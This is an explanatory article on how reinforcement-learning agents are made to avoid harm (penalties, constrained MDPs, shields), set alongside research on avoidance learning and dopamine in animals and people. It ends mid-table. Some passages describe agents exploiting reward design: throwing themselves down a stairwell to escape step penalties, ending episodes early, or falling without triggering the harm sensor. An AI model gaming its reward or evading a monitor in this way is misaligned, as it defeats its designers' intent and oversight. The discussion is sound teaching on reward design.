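# Penalties, constraints and avoidance learning in reinforcement-learning agents

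## What avoidance means for an animal and for a learning agent

Avoidance is behaviour that prevents a harmful event, such as a rat staying out of a compartment where it once received a shock, or a person walking round a building damaged by an earthquake. Laboratory research on how animals learn avoidance began in the late 1930s as a way to study uncontrollable fear and anxiety, according to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017). A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A delivery robot trained this way should keep off the stairs, but the method doesn't make it do so unless a designer penalises the harm in the score or blocks the harmful moves.

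Avoidance can also be excessive. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, note that people who avoid things that pose no real threat may never encounter the evidence that would correct their anxiety. Someone who refuses every social gathering does not find out that most gatherings are harmless. A robot that stays out of half a building because of one bad staircase has the same problem, and it can serve only the other half.

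### The reinforcement-learning loop

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a room with an open stairwell in the floor to reach its charging dock. The robot is the agent and the room is its environment. At each time step, the robot registers its state (here, the floor tile it is on) and takes an action (here, a move to a neighbouring tile). The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 10 for reaching the dock, −10 for falling down the stairwell and 0 for everything else. The −10 is a penalty, a negative number added to the reward when something unwanted happens.

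The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five ingredients: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state carries everything about the past that still matters. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's target is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

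G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two routes lead to the dock. The long route takes six steps and is safe, so its return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90. The short route takes four steps, but on the second step the robot passes the edge of the stairwell and has a one-in-ten chance of falling in. Its expected return is 0.9 × 7.29 for the successful crossings, minus 0.1 × 9 for the falls, or about 5.66, so the long route is slightly better. If the penalty were 5 instead of 10, the short route's expected return would be about 6.11. Under the rewards and penalties its designer had chosen, the robot's best choice would then be the short route, even though it would fall in on about one trip in ten.

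A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. The agent starts with poor estimates and corrects them by the prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what happened. In temporal-difference learning, the most common method of this kind, the agent applies the following update after every step:

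V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has left, s′ is the state it has entered, and α is a small step size. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. Suppose the robot's estimate for the tile at the lip is 5 when it slips. The episode is over, so no further reward follows, and the error is −10 − 5 = −15. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to 3.5. On the next trip, the robot moves onto the lip from the tile before it, which has an estimate of 4.5. Nothing bad happens this time, but the error is 0.9 × 3.5 − 4.5 = −1.35, so the estimate for that earlier tile also drops. In this way, one fall can lower the estimates for tiles where the robot has never come to harm.

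Many agents keep the values and the policy in separate components. In the actor-critic design, the critic learns the values, the actor stores the policy, and the same prediction error trains both. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) uses this design as a model of reward learning in the brain.

If the robot always took the action with the highest estimate, it could settle on the first tolerable route and never discover a better one. So it has to explore, for instance by moving at random on one step in ten. Exploration conflicts with avoidance, because a robot that starts with no knowledge learns how bad the stairwell is by falling into it. The problem is worse for animals. Lloyd and Dayan observe that an animal facing a mortal threat can rarely risk trying out responses until it finds the best one, and that hard-wired defensive reactions remove the need for that search.

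With a few dozen tiles, the robot can keep its estimates in a table. A table is useless for a robot that perceives the room through a camera, because it almost never receives the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a many-layered neural network that takes in the image and outputs values or action probabilities. The network is useful because its estimates carry over to images it has not seen before, but this also complicates avoidance. An update that lowers the estimate for the stairwell may also lower it for other dark rectangles on the floor, such as a doormat.

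### What a negative reward is to such an agent

The update rule raises the robot's estimate when the reward is above that estimate and lowers it when the reward is below, whether or not the reward is above zero. If the robot's estimate is 5 and the episode ends with a reward of 2, the prediction error is −3 and the estimate goes down, although the reward was positive. The signs of +10 and −10 are therefore not enough reason to read them as pleasure and pain.

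How much the zero point matters depends on whether the task can end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) separates episodic tasks, in which the interaction breaks into episodes and the environment resets after each, from continuing tasks, in which it goes on without a break and every reward matters. Suppose first that the robot's task is continuing. It patrols the building forever, earning 1 for each tile it inspects, 0 for idling and −10 for a fall, after which a caretaker carries it back upstairs. If we add 10 to every reward, inspection earns 11, idling 10 and a fall 0. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so the policies keep their order. No reward is negative any more, but the ideal robot avoids the stairs exactly as before, because only the differences between rewards affect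 which policy is best.

The shift can still affect how quickly a real agent finds that policy. In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) study reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. They liken it to starting every value estimate at the mean, so that each needs to change less. The zero point also affects exploration. If all estimates start at zero and all rewards are negative, any action the agent has not yet tried looks better than those it has tried.

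In a task that can end early, adding a constant to the reward on every step changes which policy is best. Suppose a cabinet now blocks the short route in the single-crossing example. The robot can reach the dock in six steps, drive into the stairwell in two, or wander until the 50-step time limit. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1) to keep the sums simple. The penalty for falling is 10 in every row of the table, and the designer varies only the constant.

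| Added on every step | Dock (6 steps) | Stairwell (2 steps) | Wandering (50 steps) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Dock |
| −1 | 4 | −12 | −50 | Dock |
| −6 | −26 | −22 | −300 | Stairwell |
| +1 | 16 | −8 | 50 | Wandering |

A small penalty per step discourages dawdling, as designers usually intend. Once that penalty exceeds 5 points, the robot gets the highest total reward by throwing itself down the stairs, because the fall ends the step penalties. This happens even though falling still carries the largest single penalty in the task. If the robot instead receives a bonus per step, a quarter of a point is enough to make wandering earn more than going to the dock.

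Adding a constant c to the reward on each of the T remaining steps shifts the return by c × T, which can change the optimal policy because T differs from one course of action to another. (Discounting changes the factor T to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.) In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the condition for the shift to be harmless is that all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition. The paper's example of a task that doesn't is a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

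Practitioners also run into this outside toy grids. In simulated movement tasks, designers often end an episode as soon as the body leaves a desired region, because this speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined the practice on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright, and found a local optimum at which the controller ended the episode as early as it could. The paper names two common remedies, a penalty on termination and an "alive bonus" for every step before it. According to the paper, earlier work had given the danger too little emphasis. An alive bonus adds a constant to the reward at every step, so in a task with a goal to reach, it can produce the wandering shown in the last row of the table.

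A score on one task may not reveal that an algorithm is biased towards stopping. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes a pair that tests for this bias. In both, the agent can shuttle between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should stop at once. An algorithm biased towards stopping does very well on the negative version, and the bias shows up only on the positive one.

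De Asis and colleagues offer a more principled repair. An episode that has ended is equivalent to a state that loops back to itself forever with a reward of zero. If the designer subtracts a charge b from every reward, b should also be subtracted on those imaginary steps, which gives the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and a charge of 6, that value is −60. The returns for the dock and the stairwell, 5.9 and −9 before the charge, become −54.1 and −69, so the dock still has the higher return. The repair cancels any effect of the charge on the best policy, including the pressure to hurry. A designer who added the charge to make the robot faster therefore has to leave out the repair and make sure that no harmful ending gives a higher return than reaching the dock.

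### Kinds of avoidance in animals

Psychologists divide defensive behaviour more finely than reward designers usually do. Krypotos and colleagues use "escape" for getting away from harm that has already begun, and "avoidance" for preventing harm still to come. In active avoidance, the animal prevents the harm by doing something. In one classic procedure, dogs saw a light that signalled a shock and learned to jump a barrier before the shock arrived. In passive avoidance, the animal does so by holding back. An experimenter places a rat in a brightly lit compartment and opens a door to a dark one. Rats prefer the dark, so the rat goes through and receives a shock, and afterwards it tends to stay in the light.

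For the robot, keeping its wheels off the lip of the stairwell is passive avoidance. Moving aside for an approaching trolley is active avoidance, and backing out from under a trolley that has already hit it is escape. The mathematics is the same for all three, because standing still is an action with its own value. The distinction still matters when judging the result, because a robot that never moves stays clear of the stairwell but gets hit by every approaching trolley.

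In animals, a drug can affect one of these behaviours without affecting another. The elevated T-maze has one walled arm and two open ones, and rats innately fear open, high places. Staying in the walled arm counts as passive avoidance, and running to it from an open arm counts as escape. Krypotos and colleagues report that anti-anxiety drugs such as diazepam impair passive avoidance but leave escape intact, which fits other evidence that brains handle threats with partly separate circuits.

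Another division concerns what the animal learns. In Pavlovian learning, it learns what a cue predicts, and the prediction triggers a built-in response. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome that had come before food, and the food arrived whether they salivated or not. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, and the animal learns which actions lead to better outcomes. Lloyd and Dayan match Pavlovian prediction to the critic in an actor-critic agent and instrumental choice to the actor. The match is incomplete because an ordinary critic only estimates value, whereas an animal's prediction of harm also directly causes inhibition and withdrawal. Pavlovian responses can override what the animal has learned about its actions. In negative automaintenance, a cue predicts food but responding to the cue cancels the food, and animals often keep responding even though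 they lose food by doing so.

Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the expected outcome no longer follows. If the metronome sounds often enough without food, the salivation fades. Avoidance can take much longer to fade. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* models a shock-avoidance experiment as a reinforcement-learning problem. A light is the starting state, a shock follows about ten seconds later, and the animal can jump a barrier for a small penalty. The experimenters switched off the shocks when they first allowed the rodents to jump, but the rodents still jumped sooner and sooner over the next 20 trials. They kept avoiding for many more trials, and stayed put past the time when the shock used to come only after about 270 trials.

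### How can something that does not happen reinforce behaviour?

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, the food strengthens the pressing. It is harder to say what strengthens a dog's jump over a barrier when the result is that no shock comes. The absence of a shock doesn't seem enough to explain it, because shocks are absent from nearly every moment of a dog's life, and most of those moments teach it nothing about jumping. Krypotos and colleagues describe a further objection from behaviourists, who dominated psychology when the problem arose. Behaviourist principles did not allow an event that had not occurred to count as a cause of behaviour. Writing decades later, Lloyd and Dayan still call active avoidance perhaps the "most venerable puzzle" in the study of aversive learning.

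The same puzzle arises for the robot, which receives a reward of 0 both when it dodges a trolley and when it stands in an empty corridor. Any difference between the two zeros has to come from what the robot predicted beforehand. The best-known answer from psychology, the two-factor theory, also depends on a prediction, because it takes relief from learned fear to be the reward. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that the theory's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

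Someone who wants the robot to stay out of the stairwell therefore has to settle several questions besides the size of the penalty. They have to say which event counts as the harm and find a sensor that detects it. They have to choose whether the harm should lower the reward, count as a separate cost with a limit on it (the constrained Markov decision process), or be prevented by a mechanism outside the policy that stops the wheels. If they choose a penalty, it has to outweigh what the robot gains from the short route, and other penalties or rewards in the task must not cancel it out. They also have to decide how many falls they can accept while the robot learns, and work out whether it will still avoid the stairwell after months without going near the edge. Once the log shows no falls, they still have to find out why. The robot may be taking the long way round to its dock, it may have stopped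 crossing the room, or it may have found a way to fall without setting off the sensor.

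## How animals learn to avoid, and why their avoidance lasts

Psychologists first thought avoidance was a Pavlovian reflex. In early experiments, dogs that had been shocked after a signal began to flex a leg when the signal came, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the metronome. Krypotos and colleagues point out two ways the comparison fails. Dogs salivate automatically at food, whereas the experimenter had chosen leg flexion as the response that counted. Flexing the leg also prevented the shock, which suggested instrumental learning, so psychologists had to explain what rewarded the response.

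### Two-factor theory and its difficulties

Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory divides avoidance learning into two stages. First, the animal learns by Pavlovian conditioning that a tone precedes a shock, and the tone comes to evoke fear. Then the animal does something that turns the tone off or gets it away from the tone, such as jumping a barrier, and the resulting drop in fear reinforces that response. According to the theory, the animal is escaping from the tone, and avoiding the shock is only a by-product. This removes the puzzle of how the absence of a shock could reinforce a response, because the drop in fear is a real event that immediately follows the response.

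Krypotos and colleagues review later evidence that the theory had trouble explaining. In an early experiment by Solomon and others, dogs learned to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come before shocks. The experimenters then turned the shock off for good and kept sounding the buzzer, which normally makes fear fade. If fear drove the jumping, the jumping should have faded too, but the dogs went on jumping long afterward. This argument assumes that the fear had gone, which the procedure makes likely but does not prove.

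Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that arrive at fixed intervals with no tone or light beforehand, so there is no obvious cue to fear or escape from. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time could serve as the warning. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter can't remove that cue to see whether the animal is relieved.

Other experiments suggest that avoidance doesn't always need both stages. Krypotos and colleagues showed people one shape that was always followed by a shock and another that never was. They then removed the shock electrodes and asked participants to make symbolic movements towards or away from the shapes. People were faster to avoid the shock shape and approach the safe one than to do the opposite, although no movement had ever been followed by relief. In another experiment, participants first learned to sort eight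 symbols into two arbitrary groups. They then learned to press a button to avoid the shocks that followed one of the symbols. They also pressed it for other symbols in the same group, which had never been followed by a shock.

The theory also influenced exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation until the fear weakens. Therapists often discourage leaving early in case the relief rewards the escape. According to the review, patients improve about equally whether they stop while their fear is high or after it has fallen. Relief from fear may still reinforce some avoidance, but it can't explain all of it.

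### Relief and safety as rewards

Ilango, Shumake and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli*, keep Mowrer's first stage and change the second. They propose that an animal has to expect the shock before its absence can be rewarding. When the animal crosses a hurdle and no shock comes, the outcome is better than it expected. Dopamine neurons, which typically fire in bursts when a reward exceeds expectation, respond to this outcome as well. This would explain why an animal learns nothing about jumping from most of its shock-free moments.

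Another possibility is that the animal works for a sign of safety. If a tone sounds each time a rat makes the avoidance response, it reliably marks a period without shocks, and the rat may come to value it much as it values food. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*, tested this in male rats. The rats learned to cross a two-compartment box when a warning sounded, and each crossing produced a feedback tone. To make the tone less valuable to the rats, the experimenters then paired it with shock in a different chamber. When the rats returned to the box, they heard the warning 15 times, with no feedback tone and no shocks.

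These rats crossed much less than rats that had heard the tone and received the shocks separately. Another group had learned to avoid with a different feedback signal, the house light going off, and then also received the tone paired with shock. Their crossing was not reduced, so the shocks had not simply made the rats too frightened to move. The tone was absent during the test, so the rats that crossed less must have remembered that crossing used to produce it. This is strong evidence that a safety signal can reward avoidance, though it doesn't show that avoidance always needs one.

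### A shock-avoidance trial in numbers

*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (Radell, Beck and colleagues, 2015) combines several of these ideas in an actor-critic model. In the experiment being modelled, a tone sounded for 60 seconds, and then shocks came every 3.5 seconds until the rat pressed a lever or had received 99 shocks. If the rat pressed the lever during the tone, it received no shocks. The model's actor chooses among 100 actions, one of which is pressing the lever.

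For male rats, the model sets the reward at −4 for a shock and −0.2 for a lever press, to represent the effort. The discount factor is 0.9 and the critic's step size is 0.05. The table uses these numbers but simplifies the rest of the model. The warning and the shock each last one time step, the chamber does not act as a cue, and the safe period afterwards has a value of 0.

| Event | Reward | Value of the warning before | Prediction error | Value of the warning after |
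|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shock, no press | −4 | 0 | −4 | −0.20 |
| 27th shock, no press | −4 | −2.95 | −1.05 | −3.00 |
| First press, no shock | −0.2 | −3.00 | +2.80 | −2.86 |
| 28th press, no shock | −0.2 | −0.90 | +0.70 | −0.87 |
| No press, shock switched off | 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.86 |

In the first row, the rat expects nothing and receives a shock, so the error is −4. The critic moves the warning's value by a twentieth of that, to −0.2. After 27 shocks, the value has reached about −3. Then the rat happens to press the lever during the warning. The press carries a penalty of 0.2 and the safe period has a value of 0, so the error is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0 − (−3), or +2.8. The error is positive even though the rat received nothing good, because the outcome is much better than the critic predicted.

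The same error trains the actor, raising the strength of the lever press from 0.01 to about 0.024 at the model's step size of 0.005. One chance press changes little when there are 99 other actions, and the training phase of the full simulation runs for 240 trials. The critic's negative value for the warning corresponds to Mowrer's first factor, and the positive error that strengthens the press corresponds to the second. However, the model requires only a prediction of harm, not a feeling of fear.

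Separating the critic from the actor may also explain why Solomon's dogs kept jumping. Sounding a buzzer without shock corrects the critic's prediction, but the actor changes the strength of an action only when the animal performs it. If a dog stood still during those trials, its tendency to jump could remain largely unchanged. Adding a safety signal, such as a light with a value of 0.5 during the safe period, would raise the error at the first press from 2.8 to 3.25 and so strengthen the press more.

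The errors should be large on the first few successes and small once the animal expects to succeed. Ilango and colleagues tested this prediction by implanting an electrode in the lateral habenula, a small region whose stimulation briefly inhibits dopamine neurons, and switching it on each time an animal made a correct avoidance response. Stimulation impaired learning when it began early in training but had no effect when it began late. If it had worked only by being unpleasant, we would expect it to discourage a well-learned response too.

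Claes, Laing and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, looked for a similar change in 82 healthy people, using a powerful 7-tesla brain scanner. The participants first learned that each of two shapes came before a burst of loud noise and that a compound of two shapes meant no noise. They could then press a button to cancel the noise, but the button worked for only one of the threatening shapes. Their presses were limited, so pressing on every trial was a poor strategy. At first they pressed about equally often for both threatening shapes, but later they pressed more for the one whose noise they could cancel and less for the other.

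The researchers compared the first four and last four trials with the avoidable shape. The early trials produced more activity in several regions that deal with threat and learning, including the periaqueductal grey, which helps control defensive reactions, and the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons. This is consistent with prediction errors that shrink as people learn, but the evidence is weaker than that from the habenula experiment because people may also have been more worried at the start. The substantia nigra result came from a cluster of only eight voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain scan, and the researchers advise caution about small clusters.

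They predicted that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which responds to learned safety, would become more active in the later avoidance trials, but a comparison of late with early trials did not show this. The region was more active when avoidance succeeded than when it failed. The "late" trials were only the fifth to eighth of a single session, and the study had no test on a later day, so it is better evidence of how avoidance starts than of why it can last for years.

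### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

Suppose the experimenter switches off the shock without telling the rat. If the rat presses the lever, no shock comes, but that was also the result of pressing while the shock was on. Only a rat that fails to press can observe that anything has changed. The last row of the table shows the missed lesson. With the shock off, doing nothing gives a slightly better outcome than pressing, because it saves the effort. A rat that presses on nearly every trial rarely gets to compare the two. (An artificial agent can have the opposite problem and forget an avoidance that it still needs.)

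Radell and colleagues describe an experiment that tested what happens when people can't avoid a threat. Participants learned to press a button to prevent an electric shock, and the experimenters later stopped giving shocks. Participants who were kept from pressing the button came to expect fewer shocks than those who still could, and their skin responses to the threat faded faster. The others could believe the button was keeping them safe, just as the rodents that needed about 270 trials to stop avoiding may have believed that jumping kept them safe. Clinicians worry about small precautions during exposure therapy, such as looking away from the thing a patient fears, for the same reason.

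Safety signals can prolong avoidance in the same way. In the rat experiment that Radell and colleagues modelled, half the animals saw a flashing light during the safe period between trials. When the experimenters switched off the shocks and removed the light, females trained with the light stopped avoiding sooner than females that had never seen it. Males showed no such difference. The model reproduced this sex difference with two changes for females, a shock value of −8 instead of −4 and a critic step size of 0.01 instead of 0.05. The two changes are therefore enough to produce the pattern, but they may not be what differs between the sexes in rats.

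How long avoidance lasts also depends on how much effort or loss it involves. Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, give the example of someone who stops driving after a serious crash. They have little reason to find out whether driving has become tolerable if public transport is almost as convenient, but they may have to drive again if it makes them late for work every day. Pressing a lever takes a rat very little effort, so these experiments are well suited to finding persistent avoidance. Avoidance may not last as long when an animal loses food or mates by it.

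With enough practice, avoidance can also become a habit that no longer depends on what the animal expects to gain. Sears and colleagues repeated their test on male rats that had received extra training. Pairing the feedback tone with shock still made these rats afraid of it, but they went on crossing the box as often as before. The timing of their crossings had also become more uniform.

The researchers then used an engineered receptor and a drug to quieten different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Quietening the posterior dorsomedial part reduced avoidance after moderate training but had no effect after extra training. Quietening the dorsolateral part reduced avoidance only in rats with extra training for which the tone had also lost its value. It seems that after long training either system can sustain avoidance, so a treatment that stopped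 only the habit would leave the animal avoiding for the sake of the outcome.

The test could not show whether the females' avoidance was a habit. Pairing the tone with shocks did not reduce their avoidance even after moderate training, which could mean that they formed a habit early. But they had also learned that the tone was dangerous only in the chamber where it came with shocks. After extra training, they froze 53% of the time on hearing the tone in that chamber, and only 5% of the time in the crossing box.

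A comparable test for people is to remove the threat while they watch. In *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training* (Franke, Melzig and Benke, 2024), 24 healthy volunteers practised avoiding shocks to either arm and saw each warning shape 30 times. The experimenter then visibly unplugged one electrode. Someone who keeps pressing the button for the unplugged arm is probably acting out of habit, as participants did in some earlier human studies.

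During training, a correct press worked only 80% of the time, and the shape stayed on the screen for about eight more seconds, so participants had to wait to find out whether they were safe. The researchers measured how strongly people blinked at sudden noises, a sign of defensive arousal, before and after the press. Defensive reactions persisted through the long training, and the researchers suggest that this may keep such precautions going. This fits poorly with the idea that avoidance lasts because each response brings relief. Someone who is never quite sure that a precaution has worked may repeat it because they are still worried. However, the study had only 24 participants, and the training took place in a single visit.

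### When freezing gets in the way

In the actor-critic model, all 100 actions start with the same strength. A real rat, however, tends to freeze when it hears a tone that has come before a shock, and while frozen it can't press a lever or cross a box. The Pavlovian learning that lets the rat predict the shock can therefore also stop it from discovering how to prevent the shock.

Badarnee and colleagues describe how most rats freeze early in training, then gradually begin to avoid instead as they learn that their actions work. Some rats go on freezing and remain poor avoiders. When researchers damaged the central amygdala, a region that drives fear reactions, these rats began to avoid. The same damage had no effect on rats that already avoided well. This suggests that the poor avoiders could avoid, but that freezing had kept them from learning or using the response.

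If an experimenter blocks the avoidance response in a trained rat, freezing can return abruptly. In the safety-tone experiment, the moderately trained rats that stopped crossing froze more during the warning. A rat that neither freezes nor avoids may have learned that there is no danger, but a rat that still avoids, even calmly, has not necessarily learned this.

Something similar happens in people when a threat gets close. In one experiment, participants steered through a computer maze to escape a virtual predator that could catch them and give them a real shock. While they kept away from it, they reported little distress, and parts of the prefrontal cortex were active. As the predator closed in, that activity fell, activity in the periaqueductal grey rose, and participants made more steering errors that helped it catch them. Badarnee and colleagues compare the change to a toggle switch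 between flexible action and built-in defence. Learned avoidance is therefore most reliable while the danger is still some way off.

### Dopamine and learning about threat

An animal could learn about threats with the same signal it uses for rewards, by treating a shock as a strongly negative reward, as the actor-critic model does. Dopamine neurons that connect to the ventral striatum fit this idea well. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019) describes how these neurons become more active when a cue predicts reward and respond less to a reward the animal already expects. Their activity dips when an expected reward fails to arrive, and also when the animal gets a puff of air in the face or a bitter taste.

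The dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, behave differently. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, recorded these neurons in mice. Their activity rose with the intensity of an air puff or a sound and with the novelty of a stimulus, but it didn't follow the value of a reward. Neither a bitter taste nor the omission of an expected reward triggered it, although mice dislike both.

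The researchers then tested whether the signal affects choice. Mice poked their noses into a central port, then moved to a port on the left or right for water. When the researchers stimulated ventral dopamine neurons as the mice received water on one side, the mice came to prefer that side. Stimulating the neurons that connect to the tail made the mice avoid it. When the researchers destroyed the tail-projecting neurons, the mice no longer learned to avoid a side where they got an air puff, but they still learned to avoid a side that gave a bitter taste or less water. If one system handled all bad outcomes as low rewards, we would expect the lesion to affect learning about all three.

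Mice with the lesion were also less cautious with unfamiliar objects. Healthy mice repeatedly approach a new object and quickly retreat, often for more than ten minutes. The lesioned mice began the same way but soon stayed near the object for longer at a time.

Another difference may help explain why avoidance lasts. The tail neurons showed no dip in activity when an expected air puff did not come. A dip would be the natural signal for weakening the prediction of threat. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida argue that its absence is useful, because an animal that forgets a predator too quickly may die, while one that remembers it for too long usually loses only some food. If they are right, avoidance lasts both because the animal lacks new evidence and because its brain may respond weakly to that evidence when it arrives.

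In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 24 thirsty mice could leave a shelter to collect water at the far end of an arena. In some sessions, a "monster", a large moving object that never hurt the mice, stood near the water. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter.

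On the first encounter, every mouse crossed the line, and most then fled without drinking. Later that day they increasingly turned back before reaching the line. Over the following sessions they got better at collecting the water, but they still hurried back to the shelter faster than mice do when there is no monster, which a measure of success alone would not have shown. The researchers conclude that the mice still predicted the threat but had overcome it to get the water.

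In 19 of the mice, the researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum. It rose when the monster charged and did not respond to water. Mice with larger responses avoided the monster more often (correlation 0.69). This correlation doesn't show that dopamine caused the avoidance, but the researchers also changed the dopamine directly. According to Harvard University's account, raising it strengthened avoidance, while suppressing it reduced avoidance and helped the mice collect water. Of the two main types of neuron in the tail, those with D1 dopamine receptors promoted avoidance, while those with D2 receptors helped the mice overcome the threat.

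The ventral striatum is involved in avoiding threats as well as pursuing rewards. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a similar monster task and destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to the ventral striatum. The mice became worse at pursuing distant water, as expected, but they also became worse at avoiding the monster, much like mice without tail dopamine. In recordings, ventral dopamine tracked how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether water or shelter, while tail dopamine tracked how close the monster was and whether the mouse was facing it. The brain thus seems to keep a separate signal for threat, but a mouse also needs the ordinary value signal to find its way to safety.

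Researchers still disagree about what the tail signal represents. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida call it a threat prediction error, but it also responds to loud tones and to new stimuli that may be harmless, so it could reflect how intense or unfamiliar an external stimulus is. Both researchers worked on all three tail-of-striatum studies above. A different group, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024), reported at a conference that the neurons carrying this signal encode an aversive prediction error while animals learn which cues predict danger.

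The evidence is more complicated in the nucleus accumbens, which forms a large part of the ventral striatum. Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Region-specific nucleus accumbens dopamine signals encode distinct aspects of avoidance learning*, recorded dopamine in its core and ventromedial shell while male mice learned to cross a box during a five-second warning. The two regions responded in opposite directions to shocks at the start of training and to the warning midway through. By the time the mice were experts, the shell's responses had faded and the core's had grown stronger. The researchers suggest that the shell helps the animal notice that the warning matters and that the core carries the error signals that consolidate avoidance. An earlier review, *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*, notes that dopamine in the ventral accumbens also rises for rewards, so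 it may signal anything important rather than harm specifically.

Other recordings from the core give conflicting evidence about dopamine's role there. In *Dopamine release at the time of a predicted aversive outcome*, Kutlu, Tat and colleagues found that omitting a shock triggered dopamine release in the core, as the relief account predicts. But in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction*, Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues concluded that dopamine in the core encodes neither the value of an aversive event nor a prediction error about it.

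In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained 11 rats to press levers for food, for company and to avoid or escape shock. They confirmed that the probes were correctly placed in the core of the nucleus accumbens in nine of the rats. Dopamine rose when the lever for food or company appeared. It fell at the shock warning, when the shock lever appeared and when the shock began, whereas three earlier lever-press studies had found increases during avoidance. Some of this conflict may come from recording animals at different stages of training, since Lopez and colleagues saw both of their signals change as training progressed. *Role of the Nucleus Accumbens in Signaled Avoidance Actions* reports that the accumbens is active when animals respond to a warning signal by avoiding danger, but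 that they can still avoid it without the accumbens.

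## Choosing between a penalty, a limit and a block, and sizing the penalty

Mice seem to keep their threat signal partly separate from their reward signal. A robot's designer can also keep the two separate, but subtracting a penalty from the reward is simpler. The designer needs only a sensor that detects each fall down the stairwell and a number to subtract, and standard training algorithms work unchanged. However, other gains in reward can then outweigh the penalty, so the best policy may take a short cut that leads to some falls.

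A designer who does not want that exchange can measure harm separately from reward and set a limit on it. The robot should then earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected harm within the limit. This requires a limit that someone can justify and a training algorithm that can handle both signals at once.

A block, or shield, is stricter. A mechanism outside the policy stops the wheels before the robot crosses the edge, so the robot can't drive into the stairwell even on its first day of training. This works only if the mechanism detects every dangerous move in time and always leaves the robot a safe one. An accurate map may be enough for a stairwell. But the block can't help once the robot is sliding down a wet ramp, because stopping the wheels won't stop the robot.

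### What a limit on expected cost promises

The formal version of the limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with three additions: a cost function c, a discount factor for costs γ_c, and a limit d. In the form given by Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is to find the policy that solves

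maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The sums run over the time steps t of an episode, and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

Suppose each fall has a cost of 1, costs aren't discounted (γ_c = 1) and the limit is 0.01 per trip. A policy meets the limit if it averages at most one fall per 100 trips. The probability of at least one fall can't exceed the expected number of falls, so the chance of falling on any one trip is at most 1%. A policy that meets the limit can still have three falls in one week.

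Wachi and colleagues describe stricter versions. One requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1, and another applies the limit at every time step. For several of the best-known methods that use expected cost, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), they list no theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after it. An algorithm can still fail to meet the limit set in a CMDP.

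### A limit that no fixed penalty can meet

Penalties and limits can lead to different behaviour even when the designer knows everything about the task. Suppose the robot carries parcels between two offices and can take any of three routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but takes the robot beside the unguarded stairwell for 1 minute. The middle route earns 6 and takes it there for 0.5 minutes, while the slow route earns 4 and avoids the stairwell. The designer wants the robot to spend an average of at most 0.5 minutes per trip beside the stairwell.

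A designer who uses a penalty instead of a limit subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each minute the agent spends beside the stairwell. The table shows the resulting value of each route.

| Penalty per minute | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
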